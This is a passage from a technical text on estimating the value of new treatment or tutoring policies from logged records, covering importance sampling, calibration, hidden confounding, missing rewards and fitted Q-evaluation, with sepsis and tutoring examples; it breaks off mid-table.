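Hospital records show what a doctor did but not how likely the doctor was to do it. The analyst has to estimate this probability, $\mu$, with a model that predicts the action from the history. The model has to be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% chance of receiving the drug actually received it. A model can be good at guessing the most likely action and still be badly calibrated. Calibration matters because the value formula divides by $\mu$. In the example, the true probability that a mild patient receives the drug is 0.2, so each treated mild patient should count five times in an estimate of what would happen if everyone received it. If the model estimates the probability as 0.1, each of these patients counts ten times.

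Small errors multiply over a trajectory. If the true probability at each step is 0.80 and the model estimates it as 0.74, the weight is 3.2 times too large after 15 steps. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) reports that in a 15-step navigation task, an average error of 0.06 in these probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50%.

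The same team compared models of clinicians' choices in sepsis records, scoring each by its distance from the choices made for similar held-out patients (0 is a perfect match, 1 the worst possible). A neural network scored 0.21 for patients with the lowest organ-failure scores and 0.43 for the sickest. A nearest-neighbour model, which looks up similar past patients and counts what their doctors did, scored 0.13 and 0.20. This comparison somewhat favours the nearest-neighbour model because the benchmark also uses nearest neighbours. But the model also did better in a separate test on groups of patients whose average outcome was known. In one comparison there, an importance-sampling estimator had a squared error of 2.04 with the nearest-neighbour model and 4.65 with the neural network. The choice of model made almost no difference to an estimator that also used a fitted Q-function, because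 most of that estimator's error came from the Q-function.

Analysts often set a minimum for the estimated probabilities to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses 0.0001, which still allows a single decision to carry a weight of 10,000. A minimum also adds no evidence about actions that clinicians avoided. Calibrating the weights can reduce the error in estimates of policy value. In *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), calibration cut the average error from 2.99 to 0.71 on one set of simulated control tasks and from 0.176 to 0.110 on another.

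Tutoring software can avoid the problem by picking each exercise with a random number generator and logging the probabilities it used, so that $\mu$ is known exactly. If the log also holds everything the probabilities depended on, nothing unrecorded can have influenced the choice. Zhao recommends reporting the conditions under which each action was available along with the probabilities, since an exercise that the software could not offer has a probability of zero. A teacher who overrides the software can reintroduce confounding, because the randomisation covers only the software's own choices.

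Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that probabilities estimated from the same data often gave more accurate values than the true probabilities. If a fair coin happens to assign worked examples to 60 of 100 similar students, using 0.6 instead of 0.5 corrects for the chance imbalance. The logged probabilities are still worth keeping because they show which variables the estimate has to include.

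### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had to reconstruct their probabilities. Their coach, a chatbot built on a large language model, may use a tool (web search, code or email) at each turn and replies either concisely or in detail. Seven students produced 350 turns and rated 280 of them.

The researchers fitted one model for the choice of tool and another for the style, then multiplied the two probabilities. This assumes the choices are independent given the recorded features. The style model's probabilities were off by 5 percentage points on average, and the tool model's by about 16. An error of that size is serious because, if the true probability of a choice is 0.30 and the model estimates 0.14, the turn counts about seven times instead of about three.

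Always using a tool had the highest estimated reward, 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. That reward weights user ratings, tool success and engagement differently for people with high and low health literacy. On tool success and engagement alone, without those weights, never using a tool had the higher estimate, 0.328 compared with 0.229 for always using one. The intervals are probably too narrow because they come from resampling 23 sessions as if they were independent, when only seven people took part.

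Always using tools appeared to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, which the overall average did not show. But splitting seven people into four groups leaves an average of fewer than two per group, so the result justifies little more than collecting more data on such users. Ozolcer and Bae say that the sample limits statistical conclusions, and they evaluate each turn separately without claiming to estimate long-term value.

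### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

When an analyst suspects unmeasured confounding, a sensitivity analysis can show how much of it would change the conclusion. Let $u$ be something that the clinician saw and the records lack. The behaviour policy is then $\mu(a \mid h,u)$, while the target policy can use only $h$, which is also the set-up in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022). Namkoong and colleagues limit the influence of $u$ with a number $\Gamma \ge 1$:

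$$\frac{\mu(a \mid h,u)\,/\,\mu(a' \mid h,u)}{\mu(a \mid h,u')\,/\,\mu(a' \mid h,u')} \le \Gamma$$

for any two actions $a$ and $a'$ and any two values $u$ and $u'$. At $\Gamma = 1$ there is no hidden confounding. At $\Gamma = 2$, of two patients with identical records, one may have up to twice the odds of receiving the drug, for example 67% against 50%.

In the drug example with severity unrecorded, 34% of the treated patients died, which is odds of 0.52. With $\Gamma = 2$, the untreated patients' odds of death, had they received the drug, could be between 0.26 and 1.03, which is a death rate of 20% to 51%. Half the patients were treated, so averaging the two groups gives a death rate of 27% to 42% if everyone received the drug. The same calculation gives 15% to 26% if nobody did. These ranges do not overlap, so the analysis still supports the false conclusion that the drug kills, and would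 do so until $\Gamma$ reached about 2.1. The true $\Gamma$ is 16, because the odds of treatment were 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones. That number cannot be calculated from the records without severity, so it would have to come from someone who knows how the doctors made their decisions.

The error grows much larger if the hidden factor affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a coin flip alone decides whether a patient does well, and heads, the good outcome, also makes treatment more likely at each step. With $\Gamma = 2$, the treatment probability is 59% after heads and 41% after tails. Half of all patients do well under any policy. But among patients who received treatment at every step, the share who did well is $\Gamma^{T/2}/(1+\Gamma^{T/2})$ after $T$ steps, which is 59% after one step, 85% after five and 97% after ten. Even with unlimited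 data, off-policy evaluation would wrongly attribute this high success rate to the treatment.

The team's method therefore assumes that hidden factors affect one known decision, such as the first antibiotic order, after which staff follow protocols based on recorded measurements. In a sepsis simulation of up to five steps with a true $\Gamma$ of 5, its bounds showed that early antibiotics were better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which scales each return by $\Gamma$ or $1/\Gamma$, became uninformative at $\Gamma = 1.75$. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, standard evaluation ranked the worse of two plans higher at $\Gamma = 2$, and the bounds correctly showed that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage. The method had poor coverage beyond about ten steps, and extending it to even a few confounded decisions would need different mathematics.

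*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies bounds for processes with no fixed end. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the tightest possible bounds and uses them to learn policies, including one meant to improve on standard care.

### E-values and negative controls

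The E-value is a simpler measure for a single comparison of two treatments. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* defines it as the minimum strength of association that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

and for a ratio below 1, the analyst inverts it first. The crude result in the drug example has a risk ratio of $34/19.6 = 1.73$ and an E-value of 2.86. Severity clears that bar easily: it was four times as common among treated patients, and it multiplied the risk of death by about four. The adjusted result, 25% against 31%, has an E-value of only 1.79. So the false finding has the higher E-value. The number measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be, and gives no information about whether one exists.

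*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers name likely confounders, compare the E-value with the strength of the factors they measured, and report an E-value for the confidence interval as well as for the estimate. Balancing the recorded factors can still increase the imbalance in hidden ones, as it did in the simulations of *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification*.

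A negative control can provide direct evidence of bias. It is usually an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that shares hidden causes with the real outcome. In the drug example, it could be whether a patient was in hospital the year before treatment. If 60% of severe patients and 30% of mild ones had been, the rates would be 54% among treated patients and 36% among untreated ones. The drug cannot have caused the earlier admissions, so the two groups must have differed from the start.

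Researchers cannot tell from a gap in a negative control outcome alone what caused it. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* warns that these controls generally respond to several kinds of bias, including differences in how closely doctors looked for the outcome. *Negative controls and how to use them* therefore advises researchers to write down the suspected source of bias and its expected direction in advance.

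Finding no gap in a negative control is weaker evidence than finding one. As *Negative controls* explains, it supports the main result only if the absence of a gap would imply that the real comparison is also unconfounded. A control that does not share the hidden cause will show no gap even if that cause biases the real comparison. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates*, a breast cancer study, used hip fracture and appendicitis as controls and found no significant association after correcting for 18 tests, but did not conclude that bias was absent.

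### Rewards that are missing for a reason

Ozolcer and Bae corrected for unrated turns by modelling which turns users were likely to rate. This works if the chance of a rating depends only on recorded features, but fails if users skip the rating because they were unhappy, which statisticians call missing not at random. Suppose half of a tutor's students would score 80 on the final test and half would score 40, but 90% of the stronger students sit the test and only 50% of the weaker ones. The recorded average is 65.7, but the average would be 60 if everyone sat the test. Filling in the missing scores with predictions based on the students who sat the test keeps the same bias.

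Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs with Rewards Missing Not at Random*, use the next state to recover the missing rewards. A patient may skip a questionnaire and still have a blood test the following week. The method looks for a function $b(s,a,s')$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,b(s,a,s') \mid r,s,a\,\right] = r$$

This means that among patients with the same state, action and true reward, the function's average over their next states equals that reward. Wei and colleagues fit it to patients whose rewards are on record and apply it to the others. This is valid if the next state carries enough information about the reward and, given the state, action and reward, is unrelated to whether anyone recorded the reward.

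They tested the method on 13,943 sepsis patients by deleting rewards, mostly low ones, and comparing the results with an estimate from the complete data:

| Rewards deleted | Estimate from complete data | Error using the next state | Error ignoring the problem | Error filling in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 0.05 | 1.59 | 3.27 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 0.58 | 3.00 | 6.74 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 2.66 | 9.44 | 17.70 |

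At 20% the correction is nearly perfect. At 80% it is still the best of the three, but its estimate is more than double the correct value. The test was also favourable, because the reward was the change in an organ-failure score, which the next vital signs and laboratory results largely reflect. A missing quality-of-life score would be much harder to infer from those measurements.

### What a released dataset must preserve

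Hospitals and companies often remove or merge details before they share data. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which details an evaluation needs when there is a single decision. The released data can identify the policy's value in every case only if, for each action $a$, the ratio $\pi(a \mid h)/\mu(a \mid h)$ is the same for all histories $h$ merged into one record.

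In the drug example, a policy of treating everyone has a ratio of $1/0.8 = 1.25$ for severe patients and $1/0.2 = 5$ for mild ones, so it cannot be evaluated from a release without severity. If a coin flip had decided who received the drug, both ratios would be 2, and the release could leave severity out. But severity would still be needed to evaluate a policy of treating only severe patients, because the ratios for the drug would be 2 for severe patients and 0 for mild ones. Even randomised data can lose their value for evaluating a personalised policy if the release removes the feature that the policy uses.

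This also suggests that the hospital could protect privacy by publishing only a code that separates patients with different ratios, rather than their full histories. In 24 tests on video-recommendation data, Lee and colleagues split each merged record into at most 64 categories. Categories based on the policies being compared narrowed the range of possible differences between policies by a median of 93%, compared with 26% to 30% for categories based on general user features or chosen at random. However, someone has to decide in advance which policies the data should support.

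Time bins cause the same kind of loss. HeartSteps, a study of a physical-activity app, recorded users' steps by the minute. A later version of the study used a threshold of 150 steps in the preceding 40 minutes. When Lee and colleagues grouped the minutes into 5-minute bins, they could not tell which side of the threshold a user was on at 6–7% of 6,590 time points. With 30-minute bins, the figure was 33–51%, depending on where the bins began. Adding the 40-minute total to the binned data resolved every case.

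### Checks that should stop a project

An analyst can run most of these checks before estimating any policy's value. If one fails, the project should stop until the analyst narrows the question, changes the policy or finds better data.

- Nobody can say what a recorded action meant in practice, or whether staff carried it out.
- The state includes information from after the decision.
- The new policy often recommends actions that clinicians rarely or never took for similar patients, or the effective sample size is only a few dozen.
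- Doctors or teachers name something that drives both their choices and the outcome, and the records contain neither that factor nor a good substitute.
- The model of the behaviour policy is badly calibrated for the sickest patients, the weakest students or any other group whose treatment the new policy would change most.
- A well-chosen negative control still differs between treatments after adjustment.
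- The new policy's advantage disappears at a level of hidden confounding that the people who made the decisions consider plausible.
- Outcomes are missing more often after some actions than others, and nothing recorded later indicates what they were.
- The dataset merges patients whom the new policy would treat differently.

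## Estimating a new policy's value by reweighting past cases

Suppose a tutoring program has shown a worked example to a quarter of its students, and a new policy would show one to half of them. To estimate how students would do under the new policy, an analyst can give each student who saw the example a weight of 2 (0.5/0.25) and each student who didn't a weight of 2/3 (0.5/0.75). Importance sampling extends this idea to whole sequences of decisions. It requires only the probability of each recorded action under the old and new policies, not a model of how students learn or patients respond.

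### Changing the probability measure

The previous section gave a formula for a policy's value that weights each recorded return by a product of probability ratios. In a dissertation, Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derives it by multiplying and dividing by each trajectory's probability under the behaviour policy $\mu$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\mu(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[w(\tau)\,G(\tau)\right]$$

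The ratio $w(\tau)$ is the importance weight. Both probabilities contain the same terms for the starting state and the transitions, so these cancel and leave only the policies. For trajectory $i$, the weight up to decision $t$ is

$$w_{i,t} = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,k} \mid h_{i,k})}{\mu(a_{i,k} \mid h_{i,k})}$$

and $w_i$ is the weight after the last decision. If the records meet the coverage condition, the expected weight is exactly 1. If the target policy would produce trajectories that the behaviour policy never does, the expected weight is below 1. The average weight is therefore a useful first check.

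The ordinary estimator averages the weighted returns of $n$ trajectories:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i$$

The reweighted estimate is unbiased, so if someone collected the records many times, the estimates would average to the true value. A single estimate can still be far off. Thomas tested the method on a small grid maze with up to 100 moves, using 500,000 trajectories of an agent that moved at random to evaluate a much better policy. With returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average weighted return was 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimal places. But about 70% of the individual weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68. A small sample therefore usually gives an estimate that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high.

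The per-decision estimator removes some of this noise. An action cannot affect a reward that came before it, so each reward needs only the weight up to its own step:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,w_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}$$

The per-decision estimate is also unbiased. In the maze, its individual values ranged only from 0.80 to 1.60. But much of that improvement depended on the reward scale. When Thomas shifted the rewards so that none was negative and corrected for the shift afterwards, the largest value went back up to 60. If the only reward comes at the end, as with survival or a final test, the per-decision and ordinary estimates are identical.

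Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The result always lies within the range of the recorded returns, which greatly reduces the variance, but the estimate is biased. With a single trajectory, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, whatever the target policy. As records accumulate, the average weight approaches 1 and the bias disappears. Kalimouttou and colleagues used this estimator to evaluate their vasopressin rule.

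The weighted and per-decision ideas can be combined by dividing by the sum of the weights separately at each step:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{WPDIS}} = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\frac{\sum_i w_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}}{\sum_i w_{i,t}}$$

Thomas showed that an earlier version of the estimator, which divided by a single total of the weights across all steps, converges to the wrong value. For example, with ten undiscounted steps and a new policy identical to the one that produced the records, it gives a tenth of the true value.

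| Estimator | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None, given coverage | Very high; estimates can fall outside the possible range |
| Per-decision | None, given coverage | Usually lower, but the same if the only reward is at the end |
| Weighted | Towards the behaviour policy's value; disappears with more data | Much lower |
| Weighted per-decision | As for weighted | Similar to weighted in Thomas's maze |

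Unbiasedness helps little when the policies differ greatly. In another of Thomas's comparisons, the target policy followed one path half the time, while the behaviour policy followed it with a probability of about $10^{-47}$. More than half of the target policy's value came from that path, so the ordinary estimate was far too low in any dataset of realistic size.

### Five students by hand

In this invented example, a tutor gives each student two exercises and flips a coin each time to choose between a worked example and a problem. A quiz worth 50 points follows each exercise. The target policy starts with a worked example 80% of the time and then sets a problem 80% of the time. Each choice it favours multiplies the student's weight by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and each other choice multiplies it by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$.

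| Student | Exercises | Quiz scores | Return | Weight after first exercise | Weight after both | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Example, problem | 35 + 45 | 80 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 204.8 |
| B | Example, example | 35 + 25 | 60 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 38.4 |
| C | Problem, problem | 30 + 40 | 70 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 44.8 |
| D | Problem, example | 25 + 25 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 8.0 |
| E | Example, problem | 45 + 45 | 90 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 230.4 |
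| Sum | | | 350 | 5.6 | 6.56 | 526.4 |

The students' plain average is 70. The ordinary estimate for the target policy is $526.4/5 = 105.3$, which is above the maximum possible score of 100. The weighted estimate is $526.4/6.56 = 80.2$. Using only the weight accumulated up to each quiz score's own exercise gives a per-decision estimate of 96.4 and a weighted per-decision estimate of 78.9.

The ordinary estimate is too high because two of the five students got the target policy's most likely sequence, when coin flips would produce it for one in four on average. This makes the average weight 1.31 instead of 1. For the same reason, the ordinary estimate depends on where the scale's zero is set. If the analyst subtracts 50 from every return, computes the estimate and adds 50 back, the result is 89.7 instead of 105.3. The weighted estimate is 80.2 either way.

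For a deterministic policy that always gives an example and then a problem, students A and E would each have a weight of 4, and the others would have a weight of zero. The weighted estimate would be 85, based on two students.

### How the sample shrinks

Fewer patients match a new policy with every extra decision. Most learned policies are deterministic, so a single disagreement between the policy and a recorded decision gives that patient's trajectory a weight of zero. With 80% agreement at each step, about 107 of 1,000 patients still match after ten steps and about 12 after twenty. Keeping 107 matching patients after twenty steps would require about 9,300 records.

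The usual summary of this loss is the effective sample size, as used by Sun and Tang in their sepsis study:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If $m$ trajectories share the same weight and the rest have zero, this equals $m$, so in the example above it is the number of matching patients. When the nonzero weights vary, it is lower than the number of trajectories with nonzero weight. For the five students, it is 3.1 under the 80% policy and 2 under the deterministic one.

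With 12 effective patients, the estimate is very imprecise. If three died, the estimated death rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 57%. If none died, the weighted estimate is 100% survival, and an interval from resampling the patients has no width because every resample gives the same estimate.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports such losses in real sepsis records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Even under a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action for each state, only 167 did. The unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100.

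The effective sample size can be too small even when the horizon is short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, with six treatment options and only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94. The most common treatment went to 59% of patients and the least common to 1.7%. Rhee ruled out importance sampling and used a fitted model instead.

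Reweighting can work much better when the records come from a randomised trial. The trial of *Drink Less*, an app for reducing alcohol consumption, assigned actions with known probabilities. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) used the trial's data to compare policies that kept some randomness. No weight exceeded 2.375, and the selected policy's effective sample size was 58.9% of the number of decision points.

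The effective sample size measures only how equal the weights are. If 1,000 trajectories all have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is 1,000, but the average weight of 0.01 shows that the trajectories the target policy would usually produce are missing. Analysts should therefore report the average weight and the largest weights alongside the effective sample size.

### Keeping more of the data

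The analyst can clip the weights, setting a maximum so that no single trajectory dominates. With a maximum of 2, the ordinary estimate for the five students falls from 105.3 to 86.2, and the weighted estimate from 80.2 to 79.3. Clipping reduces variance but adds bias, because it reduces the weight of the trajectories that most resemble the target policy. A maximum can also be too high to help. Sun and Tang's maximum grows with the number of steps, $H$, as $1.438^{H}$. For an 80-hour stay, it is about 38 with 8-hour steps and about 4 trillion with hourly steps.

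**Shortening the horizon.** The analyst can evaluate a policy that applies the new rules to only the first few decisions and then returns to usual care. Unlike using longer time steps, this doesn't blur the timing of treatment. After the switch, the evaluated policy is the same as usual care, so the weights stop changing. With 80% agreement at each decision, 328 of 1,000 patients still match after five decisions. But this estimates the value of using the new policy for five decisions, which may be a poor guide to the value of using it throughout.

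**Evaluating a policy closer to current practice.** A stochastic policy gives some probability to several actions, so a disagreement lowers the weight without making it zero. Sun and Tang mixed the recommended action $a^{*}$ with the estimated habits of clinicians:

$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a^{*}\} + \varepsilon\,\hat{\mu}(a \mid s)$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. For two possible actions and 80% agreement, the expected effective sample size per 1,000 records is approximately:

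| Share of clinicians' habits, $\varepsilon$ | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deterministic) | 107 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 158 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 545 | 297 |
| 1 (current practice) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A small amount of mixing enlarges the sample only slightly. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the sample is much larger, but the estimate describes a policy that follows the recommendation only half the time and otherwise does what clinicians already do. If a hospital uses the deterministic version, its patients receive a policy that nobody has evaluated. Gottesman and colleagues argue that stochastic policies may suit medicine anyway, because a doctor could see several recommendations, each with a confidence level, and choose among them.

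**Marginalised ratios.** Multiplying ratios over a whole history makes the weights explode, but the expected reward at step $t$ depends only on how often each state and action occur at that step. *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation* (2024) uses this form of the estimator, which, with discounting added, is

$$\hat{J}_{\text{marg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})}{d_t^{\mu}(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})}\,r_{i,t}$$

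where $d_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$ under policy $\pi$. Suppose that at the twentieth exercise, 70% of students would have a sound grasp of the material under the target policy, compared with 50% under the old one. For a sound student who received the recommended exercise, the ratio is $(0.7/0.5) \times (1/0.8) = 1.75$. The product of twenty ratios for a fully matching student would be about 87.

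This gain requires the Markov assumption. If the state omits something that matters, such as past treatment, the estimate can be biased even with unlimited data. Ordinary trajectory weights do not need this assumption, because $\mu$ can depend on the whole recorded history. The analyst also has to estimate $d_t^{\pi}$, how often each state would occur under a policy that nobody has used, whereas trajectory weights require only the action probabilities.

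Doubly robust estimators, covered in the next section, reduce variance by combining importance weights with a fitted Q-function.

### When the matching patients needed little treatment

Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors to sepsis patients. The weighted per-decision estimator ranked it above the clinicians' policy, the learned policy and a random one.

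Only patients who received neither treatment match this policy, and they were mostly less ill. The weights can correct for this only if doctors left some severely ill patients untreated. If doctors treated every severely ill patient, dividing by the sum of the weights produces an estimate for all patients that is based only on the less ill ones.

Thomas proved that if returns cannot be negative, the ordinary estimator's expected value is never above the true value, even when coverage fails. The weighted estimator can overestimate the policy's value. In Thomas's counterexample, the target policy leads equally often to outcomes worth 0 and 1, but the behaviour policy always leads to the outcome worth 1. The true value is 0.5, but the weighted estimate converges to 1.

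An analyst can detect this problem by comparing the reweighted group with the full group before the first decision. No policy can change patients' condition on arrival, so both groups should have the same average age and organ-failure score at that point. If the average score is 7 in the full group and 3 in the reweighted group, the estimate describes patients who were healthier than the full group.

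Length of stay is another reason for caution. The patients whose treatment matched Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients. A patient with three decisions has far fewer chances to depart from the policy than one with thirteen, which is a simpler explanation for the difference than a better policy shortening stays.

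### Unfair comparisons between policies

Analysts usually compare two policies to find out which is better. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill call a selection method fair if it is at least as likely to choose the best policy as to choose any other. With two policies, a fair method must pick the better one at least half the time. Importance sampling often fails this test, even when its estimates are unbiased.

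In one of their examples, trajectories last either 2 or 80 steps, with equal probability. Policy X almost always takes an action that earns a point per step in the short trajectories, and policy Y almost always takes the other action, which earns a point per step in the long ones. The records come from an agent that chose between the two actions at random.

| | Value when actually run (median) | Ordinary estimate (median) | Weighted estimate (median) |
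|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Policy Y | 39.52 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Policy Y is about 28 times better than policy X, but both estimators rank it far below X. A typical 80-step record matches policy Y at about half its steps, which gives it a weight of around $10^{-56}$, while a short record can have a weight of almost 4. The estimates are therefore based almost entirely on the short records.

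This could easily happen with a tutor that students are free to leave, because a bad policy makes them quit early and importance sampling favours short trajectories. The bias can go the other way when every step carries a penalty instead of a reward, because an ordinary estimate that misses the long trajectories then makes the policy that produces them look better than it is. In a hospital, short stays include both quick recoveries and early deaths, so the direction of the bias depends on which are more common among the matching patients.

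To detect this bias, the analyst can compare each trajectory length's share of the total weight with its share of the records. In the example, long trajectories make up half the records and have almost none of the weight. Doroudi and colleagues correct for this by computing a weighted estimate separately for each length $\ell$ and then combining them:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{PH}} = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,T_i=\ell} w_i\,G_i}{\sum_{i:\,T_i=\ell} w_i}$$

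where $T_i$ is the length of trajectory $i$. If the policy cannot affect length, $p_\ell$ is the share of records with that length, and this version chose correctly in the example. If the policy does affect length, as when a tutor drives students away, the shares under the new policy are unknown. The team's approximation for that case worked reasonably well in a second simulation, but it still favoured the worse policy when the two were close in value.

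Comparisons can be unfair even when all trajectories have the same length. In another example, each trajectory has 200 steps, and an agent can either earn 1 point at a time by repeatedly returning to the start of a chain or move through ten states without reward and then earn 10 points per step. The short-sighted and patient policies have the same distribution of weights, so examining the weights would not reveal that one policy has an advantage. With 1,000 trajectories, the ordinary estimator still wrongly ranked the short-sighted policy higher about 60% of the time, and the weighted estimator did so about 95% of the time, because high rewards followed only from sequences of actions that were rare in the records. Doroudi and colleagues point out that a fitted model, or a person looking briefly at the data, could spot this pattern.

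They also give a condition that guarantees fairness for the ordinary estimator when returns cannot be negative:

$$w^{\max}_1 V^{\max}_1 + w^{\max}_2 V^{\max}_2 \le |J_1 - J_2|\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}}$$

Here $w^{\max}$ and $V^{\max}$ are the largest possible weight and return for each policy, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the policies' true values. If two deterministic policies each agree with 80% of clinicians' choices, returns range from 0 to 100, and the true values differ by 5 points, the condition requires about 48,000 records with ten steps and about 4.2 million with twenty. The condition assumes the worst case, so fewer records may be enough in practice. But meeting it guarantees only that the analyst is at least as likely to pick the better policy as the worse one.

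### Inspecting the most influential records

When an estimate depends on a few trajectories, someone can read them. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, define a record's influence as the change in the estimate after removing it. For weighted importance sampling, the influence of trajectory $j$ is

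$$I_j = \frac{w_j\,(\hat{J}_{\text{WIS}} - G_j)}{\sum_i w_i - w_j}$$

A trajectory is influential if it has a large share of the weight and an unusual return. Removing student E from the earlier example lowers the weighted estimate from 80.2 to 74.0, a change of 7.8%. Removing student D raises it to 81.0, a change of 0.9%. With the 5% threshold that Gottesman and colleagues used in their experiments, an expert would review E but not D.

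They tried the approach on intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, using a fitted Q-function instead of importance weights. Of 6,863 recorded steps from 346 patients, six exceeded the threshold. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp, untreated fall in blood pressure in a patient who was alert and otherwise stable. An intensive-care doctor judged it either a measurement error or a brief episode of no clinical importance. In another case, treatment seemed to arrive one step late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the team corrected each record, it no longer exceeded the threshold.

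A trajectory's influence depends on the estimator as well as the data. In a simulation of cancer treatment, the five most influential trajectories differed between the ordinary, weighted and per-decision estimators. An analyst who switches estimators therefore has to review the influential trajectories again.

An estimate can be unsound even when no single record influences it. Suppose 25 patients match a policy of never treating, and all of them have mild illness and survive. Each patient's return equals the estimate, so every influence is zero and removing any one patient would leave the estimate unchanged. But the estimate provides no information about how the policy would affect severely ill patients.

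## Estimating a new policy's value with fitted models

Importance sampling evaluates a new policy using only the records of patients or students whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen. An analyst willing to assume more can use every record to learn how people respond to each action, and then calculate what the new policy would achieve. The analyst can build a model of the patient or student and run the policy in it, or fit the policy's Q-function directly, as fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does.

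### Simulating the policy

To build the model, the analyst uses regression to estimate the reward that follows each action in each state and the probability of each next state. The Bellman equation then gives the value of any policy in this model. If there are too many states to solve the equation exactly, the analyst can simulate thousands of patients and average their returns.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that this approach works well when every combination of state and action appears often in the records. In most real problems, many combinations never appear, and the regression has to generalise from similar ones. If the regression assumes the wrong form for the true process, the estimate is biased, and the size of the bias generally cannot be determined from the data.

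A full model also predicts more than the task requires. Simulating an intensive-care patient means predicting dozens of vital signs and laboratory results at every step, but the goal is to estimate a single number, the policy's value.

### Fitted Q-evaluation, step by step

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced FQE to check whether a learned policy would respect limits such as a safety requirement before anyone used it. They wrote it for costs. With rewards, the algorithm is:

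1. Start with any guess $Q_0$, such as zero everywhere.
2. In round $k$, compute a target for each recorded step $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)$:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s'_i)\,Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a')$$

3. Fit a regression that predicts the targets from the states and actions:

$$Q_k = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

4. After the last round, average the Q-values of the target policy's actions over the starting states.

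Every record helps, even if the target policy would not choose the recorded action $a_i$, because the method uses the policy only to choose the action in the next state.

Take an invented tutor that sets two exercises, each followed by a quiz worth 50 points. The target policy gives worked examples to students with a shaky grasp and problems to those with a sound one. There are six recorded steps, no discounting, and $Q_0 = 0$:

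| Student | Exercise | Quiz score | Next state | Target in round 1 | Target in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaky | Example | 30 | Sound | 30 | 30 + 42 = 72 |
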